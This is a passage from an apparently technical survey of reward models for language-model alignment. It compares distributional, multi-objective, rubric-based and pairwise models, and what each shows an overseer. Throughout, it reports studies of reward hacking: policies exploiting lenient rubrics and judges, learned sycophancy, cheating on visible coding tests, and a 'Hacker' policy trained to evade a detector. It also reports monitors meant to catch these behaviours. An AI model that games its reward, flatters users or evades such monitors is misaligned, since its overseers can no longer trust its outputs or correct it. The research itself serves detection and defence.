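The spreads still let the model predict patterns that are impossible with scalar scores. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. B beats C almost every time, and A beats B 63% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. With scalar scores, A would have to beat C at least as often as B does.

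Categorical distributions can produce preference cycles. Suppose response A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine combinations, because its 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, and its 9 beats all of B's scores. B also beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. All three average 5, so an overseer who looks only at the means will see a tie.

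But with three independent distributions, the weakest of the three majorities in a cycle can't exceed about 61.8%. In population (c), where a third of people hold each of three rankings, all three majorities are 67%, so no categorical model of this kind can reproduce that cycle.

This is because the model draws the two scores independently, as if a different person had rated each response, whereas a real annotator judges both. If everyone in (c) gives 3 to their favorite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, each response gets each score from a third of the people, so the three distributions are identical and the model predicts ties. The cycle depends on which person gave which scores, and separate distributions don't record that.

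These models also can't show who disagrees with whom. Suppose half of people rate response A at 5 and half rate it at 1, and the same is true of response B. If the same people like both, nobody cares which one the policy gives, but if the people who like A dislike B, everyone cares. Zhang and colleagues partly allow for this during training by assuming that scores are more closely correlated when more annotators call the pair a tie. But the trained model outputs only a mean and a variance for each response, so an overseer can't read the correlation from it.

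*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate distributions with a set of complete reward functions, each of which scores every response. Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, these functions are meant to disagree. They are trained so that the share of functions scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it, and the training doesn't require knowing who cast which vote. Three functions, one for each ranking, reproduce the cycle in (c) exactly.

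Even so, an overseer shouldn't assume that each function describes a real group of people. In population (b), half the people rank the responses A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A. Two functions with those rankings fit the even votes perfectly, but so do two functions that rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. The natural compromise is C under the first pair of functions and B under the second.

Annotator-conditioned models address this by taking the annotator's identity as an input and predicting each person's judgments, so an overseer can ask who would object to a response. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), which studied predictions of people's opinions about texts, found that the models were more accurate for annotators who tended to agree with others. They are therefore least reliable for the people whose views a majority label already leaves out. The models were not significantly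 more accurate for annotators who had supplied more training labels, so collecting more labels from each person may not solve the problem, though the evidence is only correlational.

Unusual annotators are also hard to distinguish from annotators with little data. When Huang and colleagues estimated how reliable each MultiPref annotator was, most scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but a long tail scored below 0.4, mainly people who had labeled very few examples. An overseer could mistake these people for a dissenting minority when their low scores reflect a lack of data.

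## Reward models with several named scores

A distributional reward model can show that people disagree about a response, but not which of its qualities they disagree about. A multi-objective reward model gives each response a vector, or list, of scores for named qualities such as correctness and safety. A separate rule then combines those scores into a reward. (The General Preference Model also gives each response several numbers, but it learns them without names.)

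### Scores learned from ratings

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each rating is on a five-point scale, recorded as 0 to 4. Their reward model works like a scalar one, except that its last layer outputs five numbers instead of one. Training minimizes the squared difference between each number and the annotators' rating for that attribute.

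Ratings contain information that comparisons lose. A predicted 4 for correctness is meant to mean the same thing for every prompt, whereas Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. Ratings also record how much two responses differ.

But the HelpSteer2 team discarded much of the disagreement between annotators. It kept the three ratings of each response that agreed best, and dropped prompts where those three still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. In all, it excluded about half of the annotations. The five scores describe a response in more detail than one score would, but they come from data in which people agree unusually well.

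Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, extended the approach to 19 scores, learned from eight datasets. Their model, ArmoRM, also chooses how much each score counts. A small network reads the prompt and gives each score a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1:

R(x,y) = Σ g_k(x) · r_k(x,y)

Here r_k(x,y) is the response's score for quality k, and g_k(x) is that quality's weight for this prompt. Safety can have a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and almost none when a student needs help with algebra. The team trained the weights on ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6.

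### Rubrics as rewards

ArmoRM uses the same 19 qualities for every prompt, while a rubric lists criteria for one particular prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the usual formula for the reward:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where s_k is 1 if an AI judge finds that the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight. The reward is the share of the available points that the response earns.

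Suppose two responses to "Explain opportunity cost in economics" are scored using a rubric with four criteria. The first is a correct but dense textbook definition. The second tells an easy-to-follow story about a concert, but wrongly defines opportunity cost as the value of everything given up rather than of the best alternative.

| Criterion | Weight | Textbook definition | Concert story |
|---|---|---|---|
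| Defines the cost as the value of the best alternative | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes no false statement | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives an everyday example | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids jargon | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An overseer can see from the separate scores that one response is correct but hard to read, and that the other is readable but wrong. The summed scores are equal, so training a policy on them does not favor the correct answer. An overseer who noticed this could double the weights of the first two criteria, which would give the definition 0.67 and the story 0.33.

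Ties like this are common because there are far more patterns of grades than totals. Ten equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria allow 1,024 patterns but only 11 totals, and 252 of the patterns have the same middle total.

### What the sum does to cycles

A fixed weighted sum of the scores gives each response one number, so the resulting preferences are transitive, like those of a scalar reward model. ArmoRM's weights vary between prompts, but all responses to the same prompt share them, so its preferences among those responses can't form a cycle either.

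The vector does contain enough information to produce a cycle. Suppose the three explanations of opportunity cost have these scores:

| Response | Vividness | Precision | Brevity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (concert example) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B (textbook definition) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C (single sentence) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

As before, an annotator who picks whichever response wins on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model with named scores can therefore predict this cycle if it compares responses by majority vote across the scores, but not if it adds the scores. An overseer who reads the table can see that the winner depends on which quality matters most, while someone who reads only the sums can't tell this conflict from indifference.

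If the developer trains the policy on the sum of the scores, the separate scores only give people more information to read. They can be more useful if the developer also uses them in training. Wang, Dong and colleagues propose SteerLM 2.0, a method that uses all five predicted scores to teach a policy to follow instructions with several requirements.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes another use of ArmoRM's scores. Its experiment trained a small policy on preferences built from mixtures of these scores, then tested the policy on five scores, three of which were not used in training. An overseer could use held-out scores to look for damage that the training reward misses. But ArmoRM computes all 19 scores from the same frozen network, so if that network represents two responses identically, each score will be the same for both.

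### Whether the scores fit their names

Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue for named scores with an example. Suppose a response earned 40% of its reward for helpfulness and 60% for length. An overseer who saw this breakdown would suspect a bias towards long answers, and could fix it by basing the reward entirely on helpfulness.

This works only if the helpfulness score doesn't itself reward length. In ArmoRM, most scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so an overseer could have given verbosity no weight and still rewarded long answers. The team corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, so that their correlations with verbosity were zero on the UltraFeedback dataset. A score with zero correlation across a whole dataset can still favour long answers on some kinds of prompt and short answers on others.

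Two scores with different names may also contain almost the same information. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, so either one accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Nearly all the responses were coherent, and HelpSteer2 suggests that differences in helpfulness therefore came mainly from factual accuracy. Even if this explains the correlation, an overseer who sees both scores rise has little more evidence than one who sees a single score rise, and a reward that includes both counts much the same quality twice.

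Annotators also agree more on some scores than on others. After the team's filtering, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was about 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Agreement on coherence is low partly because the ratings varied little, averaging 3.64 out of 4. Whatever the cause, a small difference in predicted coherence is weak evidence of a difference that readers would notice.

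*reward-lens* (2026) measured how early in the network a preference between two responses forms in ArmoRM and in Skywork, a scalar reward model. In Skywork, the score gap consistently reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached half its final size earlier on average, and the point varied much more between pairs. The study attributes this to ArmoRM's several scores and changing weights, but the two models also differ in their training. The timing of a preference also doesn't show whether a score called "honesty" measures honesty. To check that, an overseer would have to change the honesty of a response while keeping everything else the same, and see which scores changed.

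### Where the weights come from

ArmoRM learned its weights from ten datasets of comparisons, so they reflect what made one response win over another in that data, including any bias of the people or AI models that labeled it, rather than a decision about what should count. The weights also differ for every prompt, so an overseer can't approve one set for all prompts.

Even deliberately chosen weights can mislead, because a score's influence on the reward also depends on how much the score varies. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence. If a developer weighted them equally, a typical difference in helpfulness would change the reward about twice as much as a typical difference in coherence.

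AI judges that read a rubric and then pick a winner may not follow its priorities. In *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave judges rubrics written by people. One judge recognized that a response lacked the complete, reusable code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Adding up the grades for each requirement with a fixed formula prevents this, but a response can then fail an essential requirement and still win by meeting several minor ones.

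### Missing and mistaken criteria

An overseer can read every criterion in a rubric and still overlook what it leaves out. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured how often models leave out criteria that people consider essential. They chose 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, such as ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses. The judge DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the better response 57.8% of the time with rubrics it had generated itself and 84.9% of the time with the experts' rubrics. The gap was between 22 and 28 percentage points for all seven judges tested. It would probably be smaller on ordinary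 pairs, but it shows that these judges could apply good criteria much better than they could write them.

The five generation methods in the study recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. Some of those could still be reasonable, but many checked details nobody had asked for. When a user asked for code to convert every possible SQL query into another format, the experts' rubric required the response to say that this was unrealistic. The generated rubric treated "all cases" as a requirement, so it rejected the honest response and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete.

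*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of such situations. Each task provides a small set of documents and requires a firm conclusion that the documents can't support. A hidden certificate specifies which claims an honest answer may make. The model under test writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then writes an answer designed to score well on the rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer and an honest one. Claude Opus 5 separately checks its own answer against the certificate. The rubric fails if an answer that violates the certificate scores at least as high as the honest one.

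Across 150 tasks, rubrics from eleven models failed between 8% and 26% of the time. One task was to give the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents contained no trials of whether it prevents infection and gave no probability. One criterion in the generated rubric still gave full marks for "0.0%", which treats an absence of evidence as evidence of no effect. The unsupported answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

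On 45 especially hard tasks, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the certificates never failed. Poor criteria therefore explain the failures better than task difficulty does, although with only 45 tasks, the true failure rate of the certificate-based rubrics could be as high as about 6%. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models tested, but 22% to 49% of their rubrics still failed.

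These figures depend heavily on the model that checks the answers. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping the rubrics, answers and scores for the 45 hard tasks fixed, the failure rate was 33% with one checker and 76% with another. An overseer can conclude that the problem exists, but any one rate reflects the checker as well as the rubrics. The high-scoring answers also came from a model that had read the rubric and was trying to exploit it, so the rates don't show how often a model would find the same weaknesses during ordinary training.

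Developers can repair some rubrics before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly have one model look for poor answers that a rubric would accept and another revise the rubric to reject them. This raised average accuracy on nine sets of paired responses from 70.1% to 77.1%. The method can't fix defects that neither model recognizes.

### What happens when policies train on rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. During training, a weak judge graded responses on the rubric's criteria in some runs, and a strong judge did so in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses on the same criteria, so the team could separate the training judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric.

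The weak judge increasingly gave the policy credit it didn't deserve. Among the medical criteria the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Common mistakes included giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, or when it only implied something it had to state.

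The strong judge didn't solve the larger problem. On the medical questions, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things. Criteria for the presence of a fact, disclaimer or format had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for the absence of errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. After training, responses met 42.5% of the first group, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down slightly from 51.6%. With equal weight on the two groups, the trained policy's average would still have risen by about 6 points. Changing the weights alone would therefore not have exposed the decline,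 and the rubrics probably needed better checks for errors as well as more weight on them.

Factual correctness fell, and the team found that the number of incorrect claims rose during training. Both findings count against the explanation that the panel simply disliked long answers when it had no rubric to follow. But the comparison used no human readers, each configuration had only one training run, and the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline is a correlation. A better judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

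Yang, Guo and colleagues found a similar divergence on benchmarks that the policy hadn't trained on. They graded an 8-billion-parameter policy's medical answers with the judge used in training and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. If the training judge were simply too generous by a constant amount, there would still be a gap, but the two scores would rise and fall together.

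Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so the same shortcut doesn't raise the reward every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The reward on the full rubric hardly changed for the kinds of question used in training.

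Overlapping criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric states the same requirement in three ways and each version has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's score further. A more basic limit is that dropout only selects from the original criteria, so it can make a shortcut less reliable but can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. The gap between the judges remained large, at 38 points in medicine and 30 in science.

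### When one term cancels another

Reward terms can also interfere with each other when a developer adds them up. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited rewards for agents that search for documents and cite them. The rewards combined points for correct, well-supported answers with penalties for faults such as wasted searches. For each logged answer, the team made edited copies that cited a real document the agent had never retrieved, then checked whether the original scored higher.

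Under the basic reward, at least one edited copy scored as high as the original on 6.66% of 593 questions. Strengthening the penalty for citing unretrieved documents reduced this to zero. Combining the same penalty with several others resulted in a rate of 3.37%.

In one case, the edit gained 0.81 points under the basic reward, but the targeted penalty of 1.20 turned that into a loss of 0.39. The larger bundle also gave the original answer a penalty of 0.80 because its citation wasn't on the benchmark's list of supporting documents. The edit removed that penalty, so it scored 0.41 higher than the original under the larger bundle.

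The average would have misled the overseer, because edited copies lost by more on average under the larger bundle than under the targeted reward. Someone who compared the separate penalties before and after the edit would have seen one disappear as the other took effect.

A penalty can also appear in the records without affecting the policy, because Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) cancels out any penalty that every response in a group shares. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with the targeted penalty, the penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 responses, in seven groups, and canceled out completely in two of them. The policy's citations became somewhat more accurate, but there was no evidence that it cited unretrieved documents less often.

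### Is the reward too compressed?

Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute reward hacking to compression, strong optimization, and the way policies and evaluators adapt to each other. Their survey recommends vector scores and rubrics to reduce the compression, and describes models such as ArmoRM as much harder to exploit. Policies can still hack rubrics, which casts doubt on how much this remedy can achieve but doesn't refute their account, since compression is only one of the causes they name.

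The canceled penalty in HERALD fits the survey's argument best, because the separate terms show the penalty and the total hides it. In the ivermectin rubric, however, one criterion was wrong, and the error would remain no matter how the developer combined the grades. The medical rubrics rarely checked for the faults that increased during training, and keeping their grades separate wouldn't have added those checks. A longer vector helps only if someone knows what to add to it, even if a missing criterion could count as a form of compression because it leaves out part of the goal.

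RubricBench offers some support for the survey. The judge Gemini-3-Flash picked the better response 75.4% of the time with two human-written criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight. When a model wrote the rubrics, adding more left the judge's accuracy at about 57%. More detail helped when the criteria were good, but the experiment measured how well a judge chose between finished responses, not whether a policy would learn to exploit the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest rebalancing the criteria and adding specific penalties as next steps. Training policies on those revised rubrics would test whether the missing checks caused the decline in quality.

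## Detecting failures: what each kind of model shows an overseer

Reward rises both when a policy improves and when it exploits the reward, so an overseer watching the training curve can't tell the two apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sketches the typical pattern, in which the learned reward keeps climbing while people's preference for the outputs levels off or falls. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's book is about rewards that programs compute, so the problem isn't limited to learned preferences.

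Measuring how far the policy has moved from the reference model isn't enough to detect failures. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little change in KL divergence, and that severe over-optimization occurs even under strict KL limits, in both DPO and ordinary RLHF.

The most direct second signal is an outside evaluation. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping a run when its scores on that evaluation decline. The method wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, but the runs were simulated, with curves modeled on earlier measurements of over-optimization.

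Real evaluations can miss the damage caused by reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known flaw in an AI judge so that it gave extra reward to answers that praised themselves. A policy trained on this reward fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. On Arena-Hard, where another AI judge compares answers, it went from 10.3 to 10.5, so an overseer who relied on that benchmark would have missed the decline. The team suspects that the second judge shared some of the biases the policy had learned to exploit.

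A reward model that gave its own warning would therefore be valuable, even to a developer who already runs benchmarks.

### How the drift monitor works

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) make the most developed proposal for such a warning in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They use the General Preference Model (GPM), which represents each response as directions on several circles, and treat each circle as a separate axis of quality. They expect a policy that exploits one axis to change the balance between the axes.

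For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. On each axis, every response gets a score for how well it does on average against the other seven. The monitor calculates how much these scores vary among the eight responses, then turns the variances V into shares:

α_l = V_l / (V_1 + … + V_k)

Here l is the axis and k is the number of axes. The monitor compares the current shares with those at the start of training, using the KL divergence between them:

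D(t) = Σ α_l(t) · ln(α_l(t)/α_l(0))

Suppose three axes each start with a third of the variance. If the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, D is 0.15. If they become 70%, 15% and 15%, D is 0.28. Umer and colleagues set the alarm at 0.2, so it would sound only in the second case.

The alarm also triggers a correction. A controller multiplies each axis's weight by the square root of the ratio of its starting share to its current share, then rescales the weights to average 1. In the 70% case, the dominant axis's weight falls to 0.56 and the other two rise to 1.22. The controller also raises β, the KL penalty, by half. It repeats these adjustments while D stays above the threshold, then relaxes them.

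An overseer can't tell from an alarm alone what has gone wrong. Umer and colleagues say their three unlabeled axes roughly contrast helpfulness with verbosity, accuracy with fluency, and safety with directness, but someone would have to read responses to confirm this. For some prompts, one quality should also count more than the others, so the balance can shift during healthy training.

The formula also misses any failure that increases the variance on every axis in proportion, because the shares don't change and D stays at zero. A shortcut that *every* response uses causes a different problem. If all eight answers are about equally padded, the padding axis's share of the variance shrinks. If it falls to 2% and the other two axes have 49% each, D is 0.32 and the alarm sounds. But the controller's rule would more than double the weight on the padding axis, because its share is too small. Umer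 and colleagues don't test this case.

The formula does not require preferences to form cycles. A developer could calculate the same shares from the named scores of a multi-objective model. An alarm would then have a label such as "verbosity", though the label would be only as reliable as the score it came from.

### What the monitor added

Umer and colleagues' full method, GPRL, also changes how the policy learns. Before adding up the axes, it rescales the scores on each one so that the eight responses have the same spread. This keeps an axis from dominating just because its numbers are larger. They compared GPRL with training on a scalar reward using GRPO, and with two older methods, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and General Preference Optimization (GPO). All the reward models learned from the same comparisons. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length,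 and the average answer length in tokens.

| Training method | Bradley-Terry model | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.55% (1,948) | 39.45% (2,385) |
| GPO | 40.37% (1,969) | 38.98% (3,249) |
| GRPO / GPRL | 41.92% (1,893) | 56.51% (1,600) |

Under both older methods, GPM again led to lower win rates and longer answers than Bradley-Terry. GPM's extra structure helped only when training kept the axes separate.

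The alarm accounts for about a quarter of GPRL's 14.59-point lead over the scalar baseline. With the controller switched off, the policy still scored 52.84%. A version with one axis scored 44.21%. One circle is enough to represent a cycle, so the gain from adding axes probably has little to do with cycles. Using a common rescaling instead of separate ones lowered the score by about 4 points and lengthened answers to 2,104 tokens.

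Umer and colleagues also prove that their method favors a balanced response over one that exploits a single axis, provided that the exploit's weighted losses on the other axes exceed its gain. An exploit that gains 2 on one axis and loses 1.2 on each of two others scores 0.4 lower than the balanced response. If it loses only 0.8 on each, it scores 0.4 higher and training rewards it. The protection therefore depends on having axes that measure the damage. A scalar reward that gave these qualities the same weights would make the same choices.

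The controller mattered more in longer runs. After five epochs (passes through the training prompts), the policy scored 56.47% with it and 47.82% without it. This is good evidence that the correction helps, at least for one starting policy with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

These results aren't evidence that the alarm detects hacking in time, because the win rate started to fall in both runs while drift was still below the alarm threshold of 0.2. In the run without the controller, the win rate fell from 55.92% after the second epoch to 52.84% after the third, when drift was 0.11. Drift in that run reached 0.27 only later. In the run with the smaller preference model, the win rate had also started to fall by the third epoch, when drift was 0.18.

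These readings come from the end of each period, so drift may have spiked between them. By the second epoch, drift already differed between the runs with and without the controller, so either the controller had responded to a spike or the difference was chance. Full drift curves from repeated runs would distinguish these explanations, but the published plot of healthy and hacked training is only a sketch.

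The team also did not count false alarms, though one experiment suggests there would be some. With two responses per prompt instead of eight, the smaller preference model's final drift rose from 0.05 to 0.16, which the team attributes to noisier variance estimates. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch problems earlier, but it reduced the win rate to 52.44%, slightly worse than with no controller.

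### Testing the reward model before training

An overseer can look for weaknesses in a reward model before any policy exploits them, using only the model's outputs. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes a prompt or response in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, then checks whether the reward model becomes less confident in that answer. Five of the changes are to prompts, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five are to responses, such as using synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating the text.

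For each pair, the audit subtracts the model's confidence after the change from its confidence before. It then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. If confidence falls by 6 percentage points on average and the standard deviation is 12, the effect size is 0.5.

Zang and colleagues check whether a result could be due to chance by randomly reversing the signs of the individual drops many times and counting how often this produces a result as large as the real one. With 26 reward models and ten kinds of change, there are 260 tests, so about 13 would look significant at the 5% level even if every model were sound. The researchers therefore adjust their significance thresholds to limit the share of false discoveries.

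On conversational prompts, confidence fell significantly in 22 of the 26 models after at least one kind of change. It fell significantly in all 22 when the responses were in another language, and in 20 after synonym swaps. Some of the drop after a language change may be reasonable, since users usually want answers in the language they wrote in, but the drop after synonym swaps is harder to justify. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on conversation and safety.

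The audit covered models that output scores, generative judges and models trained with DPO, but it doesn't show which type is safest. ArmoRM lost confidence despite its 19 named scores, with effect sizes of 0.50 for translation and 0.35 for synonyms. Tulu 2, a DPO model, showed no significant loss, but a model that could barely tell the responses apart to begin with would also have little confidence to lose. One example of each type is too few to compare the types.

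The audit's results predicted problems in training. Zang and colleagues took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies on each, one with clean data and one with altered prompts and responses. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Picking models from the two extremes tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would across all 26. The training also used the same kinds of change as the audit, and the audit would miss any weakness a policy found outside those ten kinds.

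### Disagreement between models as a warning

Another way to find errors is to train several preference models and see where their predictions differ. Formenti and colleagues trained five General Preference Models on separate sets of prompts, then measured the variance of their predictions on 37,614 new comparisons. An AI model supplied the "true" preferences, so an error here means a disagreement with that model rather than with people.

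The ensemble's average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons and on 40.6% of the 10% where its members disagreed most. A reviewer who checked only that 10% would find errors faster than by sampling at random, but would see only about a sixth of all errors. Disagreement was a moderate predictor of error, with an AUROC of 0.670.

A simpler signal, how close the average prediction was to 50%, did better. Ranking comparisons by it gave an AUROC of 0.707, and 47.5% of the top tenth were errors. A single scalar model also produces a probability for every pair, so an overseer could try this without an ensemble, but Formenti and colleagues tested it only on the average of five models.

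They then trained two policies to search for errors. One writes a response, and the other replies with an alternative chosen to make the five models disagree. The first learns to write responses that resist this. Of the comparisons the trained pair produced, 9.6% were errors that also passed the threshold for high disagreement, compared with 4.4% for the untrained pair.

That result looks different to someone paying for labels. The second row below is the untrained pair's 4.4% divided by the fraction of its comparisons that passed the threshold, which was one tenth.

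| Comparisons sent for labeling | Share that are errors |
|---|---|
| Untrained policies, chosen at random | 34.3% |
| Untrained policies, high disagreement | About 44% |
| Trained policies, chosen at random | 19.4% |
| Trained policies, high disagreement | 29.7% |

The search found more flagged errors per comparison generated, but fewer per label bought. Because human labels cost more than generated text, a developer in this experiment would have done better to generate ordinary responses and label the ones on which the models disagreed. The trained policies might find errors that matter more, but the team hasn't yet tested whether correcting those errors makes the preference model harder to exploit.

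As with ensembles of scalar models, disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

### Looking inside a scalar model

An overseer can sometimes detect that a policy has exploited a scalar score by examining the network that produced it, but not from the score alone. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector called the Auditor on the internal activations of an ordinary scalar reward model.

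They first train a policy, the Hacker, to earn high rewards while avoiding detection. For each prompt, they find the direction in the reward model's internal space that leads from the rejected response to the preferred one. A Hacker response is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred response but moves in a different direction. The Auditor learns to separate such responses from good ones, and the Hacker adapts to the Auditor. When the developer later trains the real policy, the Auditor estimates the chance that each response is genuine and reduces the reward when that chance is low.

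With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary RLHF raised the rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and helpfulness barely changed. In coding tasks where the policy could cheat on visible tests, the rate of cheating was 56.9% without the Auditor and 18.4% with it. Averaging several reward models reduced cheating only to 40.6%. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses reduced it to 32.3%, so the Auditor's benefit did not come only from a supply of bad examples.

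These figures measure how the policy behaved, not how often the Auditor's warnings were right. The method also multiplies the reward by the Auditor's estimate, which works poorly for scores with no fixed zero. If the Auditor estimates a 10% chance that a response is genuine, a score of 8 drops to 0.8, but a score of −4 rises to −0.4. A developer would have to shift the scores above zero first.

Even so, this is stronger evidence of a useful warning than any for the drift monitor, and it comes from a scalar model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides similar evidence for its own detector, MOP, which it used to decide when to stop training on a standard reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty.

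Other tools explain a scalar model's scores but don't alert an overseer to failures. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, criticizes most of them as black boxes and gives ArmoRM's named scores as an example of a more readable design. ArmoRM needed ratings of many separate qualities, but *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* uses only ordinary comparisons to trace each score to a few readable features. *SAFER* (2025) searches a trained reward model for features related to safety, rates their relevance and keeps only those with the top rating.

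*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to describe what a reward model rewards, favoring descriptions that match the reward model's observed behavior. The developer can then write pairs of responses that target any bias the descriptions reveal, and use them to improve the reward model. An overseer can therefore investigate why a response scored well without first replacing the scalar model.

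### Dating the start of reward hacking

When an overseer suspects hacking, it helps to know when it began so that the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a setting in which the start of hacking is known. Their AI judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the response has a planted feature, such as certain words, a three-part format, a friendly closing or self-praise. The training reward is the sum, but the team also records the first judge's score separately.

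They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical questions with one planted feature at a time. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the gap between the two rewards had grown and the planted feature had become common in high-scoring responses. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

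Hacking started between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the planted feature was associated with better responses at the beginning of training. Self-praise, which was associated with worse responses, took more than 450 steps to appear in both runs. The earliest exploits may therefore be the hardest to recognize, because at first they accompany good responses.

The team gave AI agents training logs that contained the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate scores. Their own agent compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it is at several steps, and narrows the search. Its best version missed the reference dates by 20 steps on average, while general coding agents built on three Claude models missed by 45 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps found nothing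 in three of the six runs, and letting it see the rewards didn't help.

An agent can date a failure accurately and still misidentify its cause. In a medical run where the judge rewarded self-praise, one version of the team's agent gave a date that was off by one step but blamed a formatting template. A developer acting on that diagnosis would fix the wrong part of the judge.

A trial during development shows how the method can fail. An agent built on a different model correctly recognized that a policy was exploiting certain words, but dated the start to step 631 when the reference was step 116. It had compared the beginning of training with the end and skipped most of what lay between. Anyone who resumed training from just before step 631 would have kept a policy that had been hacking its reward for 500 steps. (This model wasn't part of the main comparison.)

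All six runs in the test contained hacking, so the results don't show how often an agent would raise an alarm about a healthy run. Testing agents on the two runs in which the policy never found the planted feature would have been a natural first check. Each run also had only one shortcut, which left visible traces in the text. The team leaves combinations of shortcuts for future work.

The agents read outputs and total rewards, so an overseer could use them with any reward model in this comparison, including a scalar one.

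### Comparing the five kinds of model

The table below shows what each model can represent, what an overseer can inspect, and how strong the evidence is for its warning signal. "Pairwise" means direct preference estimation, including the General Preference Model.

| | Scalar | DPO | Pairwise | Distributional | Multi-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows cycles? | No | No | Yes | Only weak ones, and not with bell curves | Only if it compares responses score by score |
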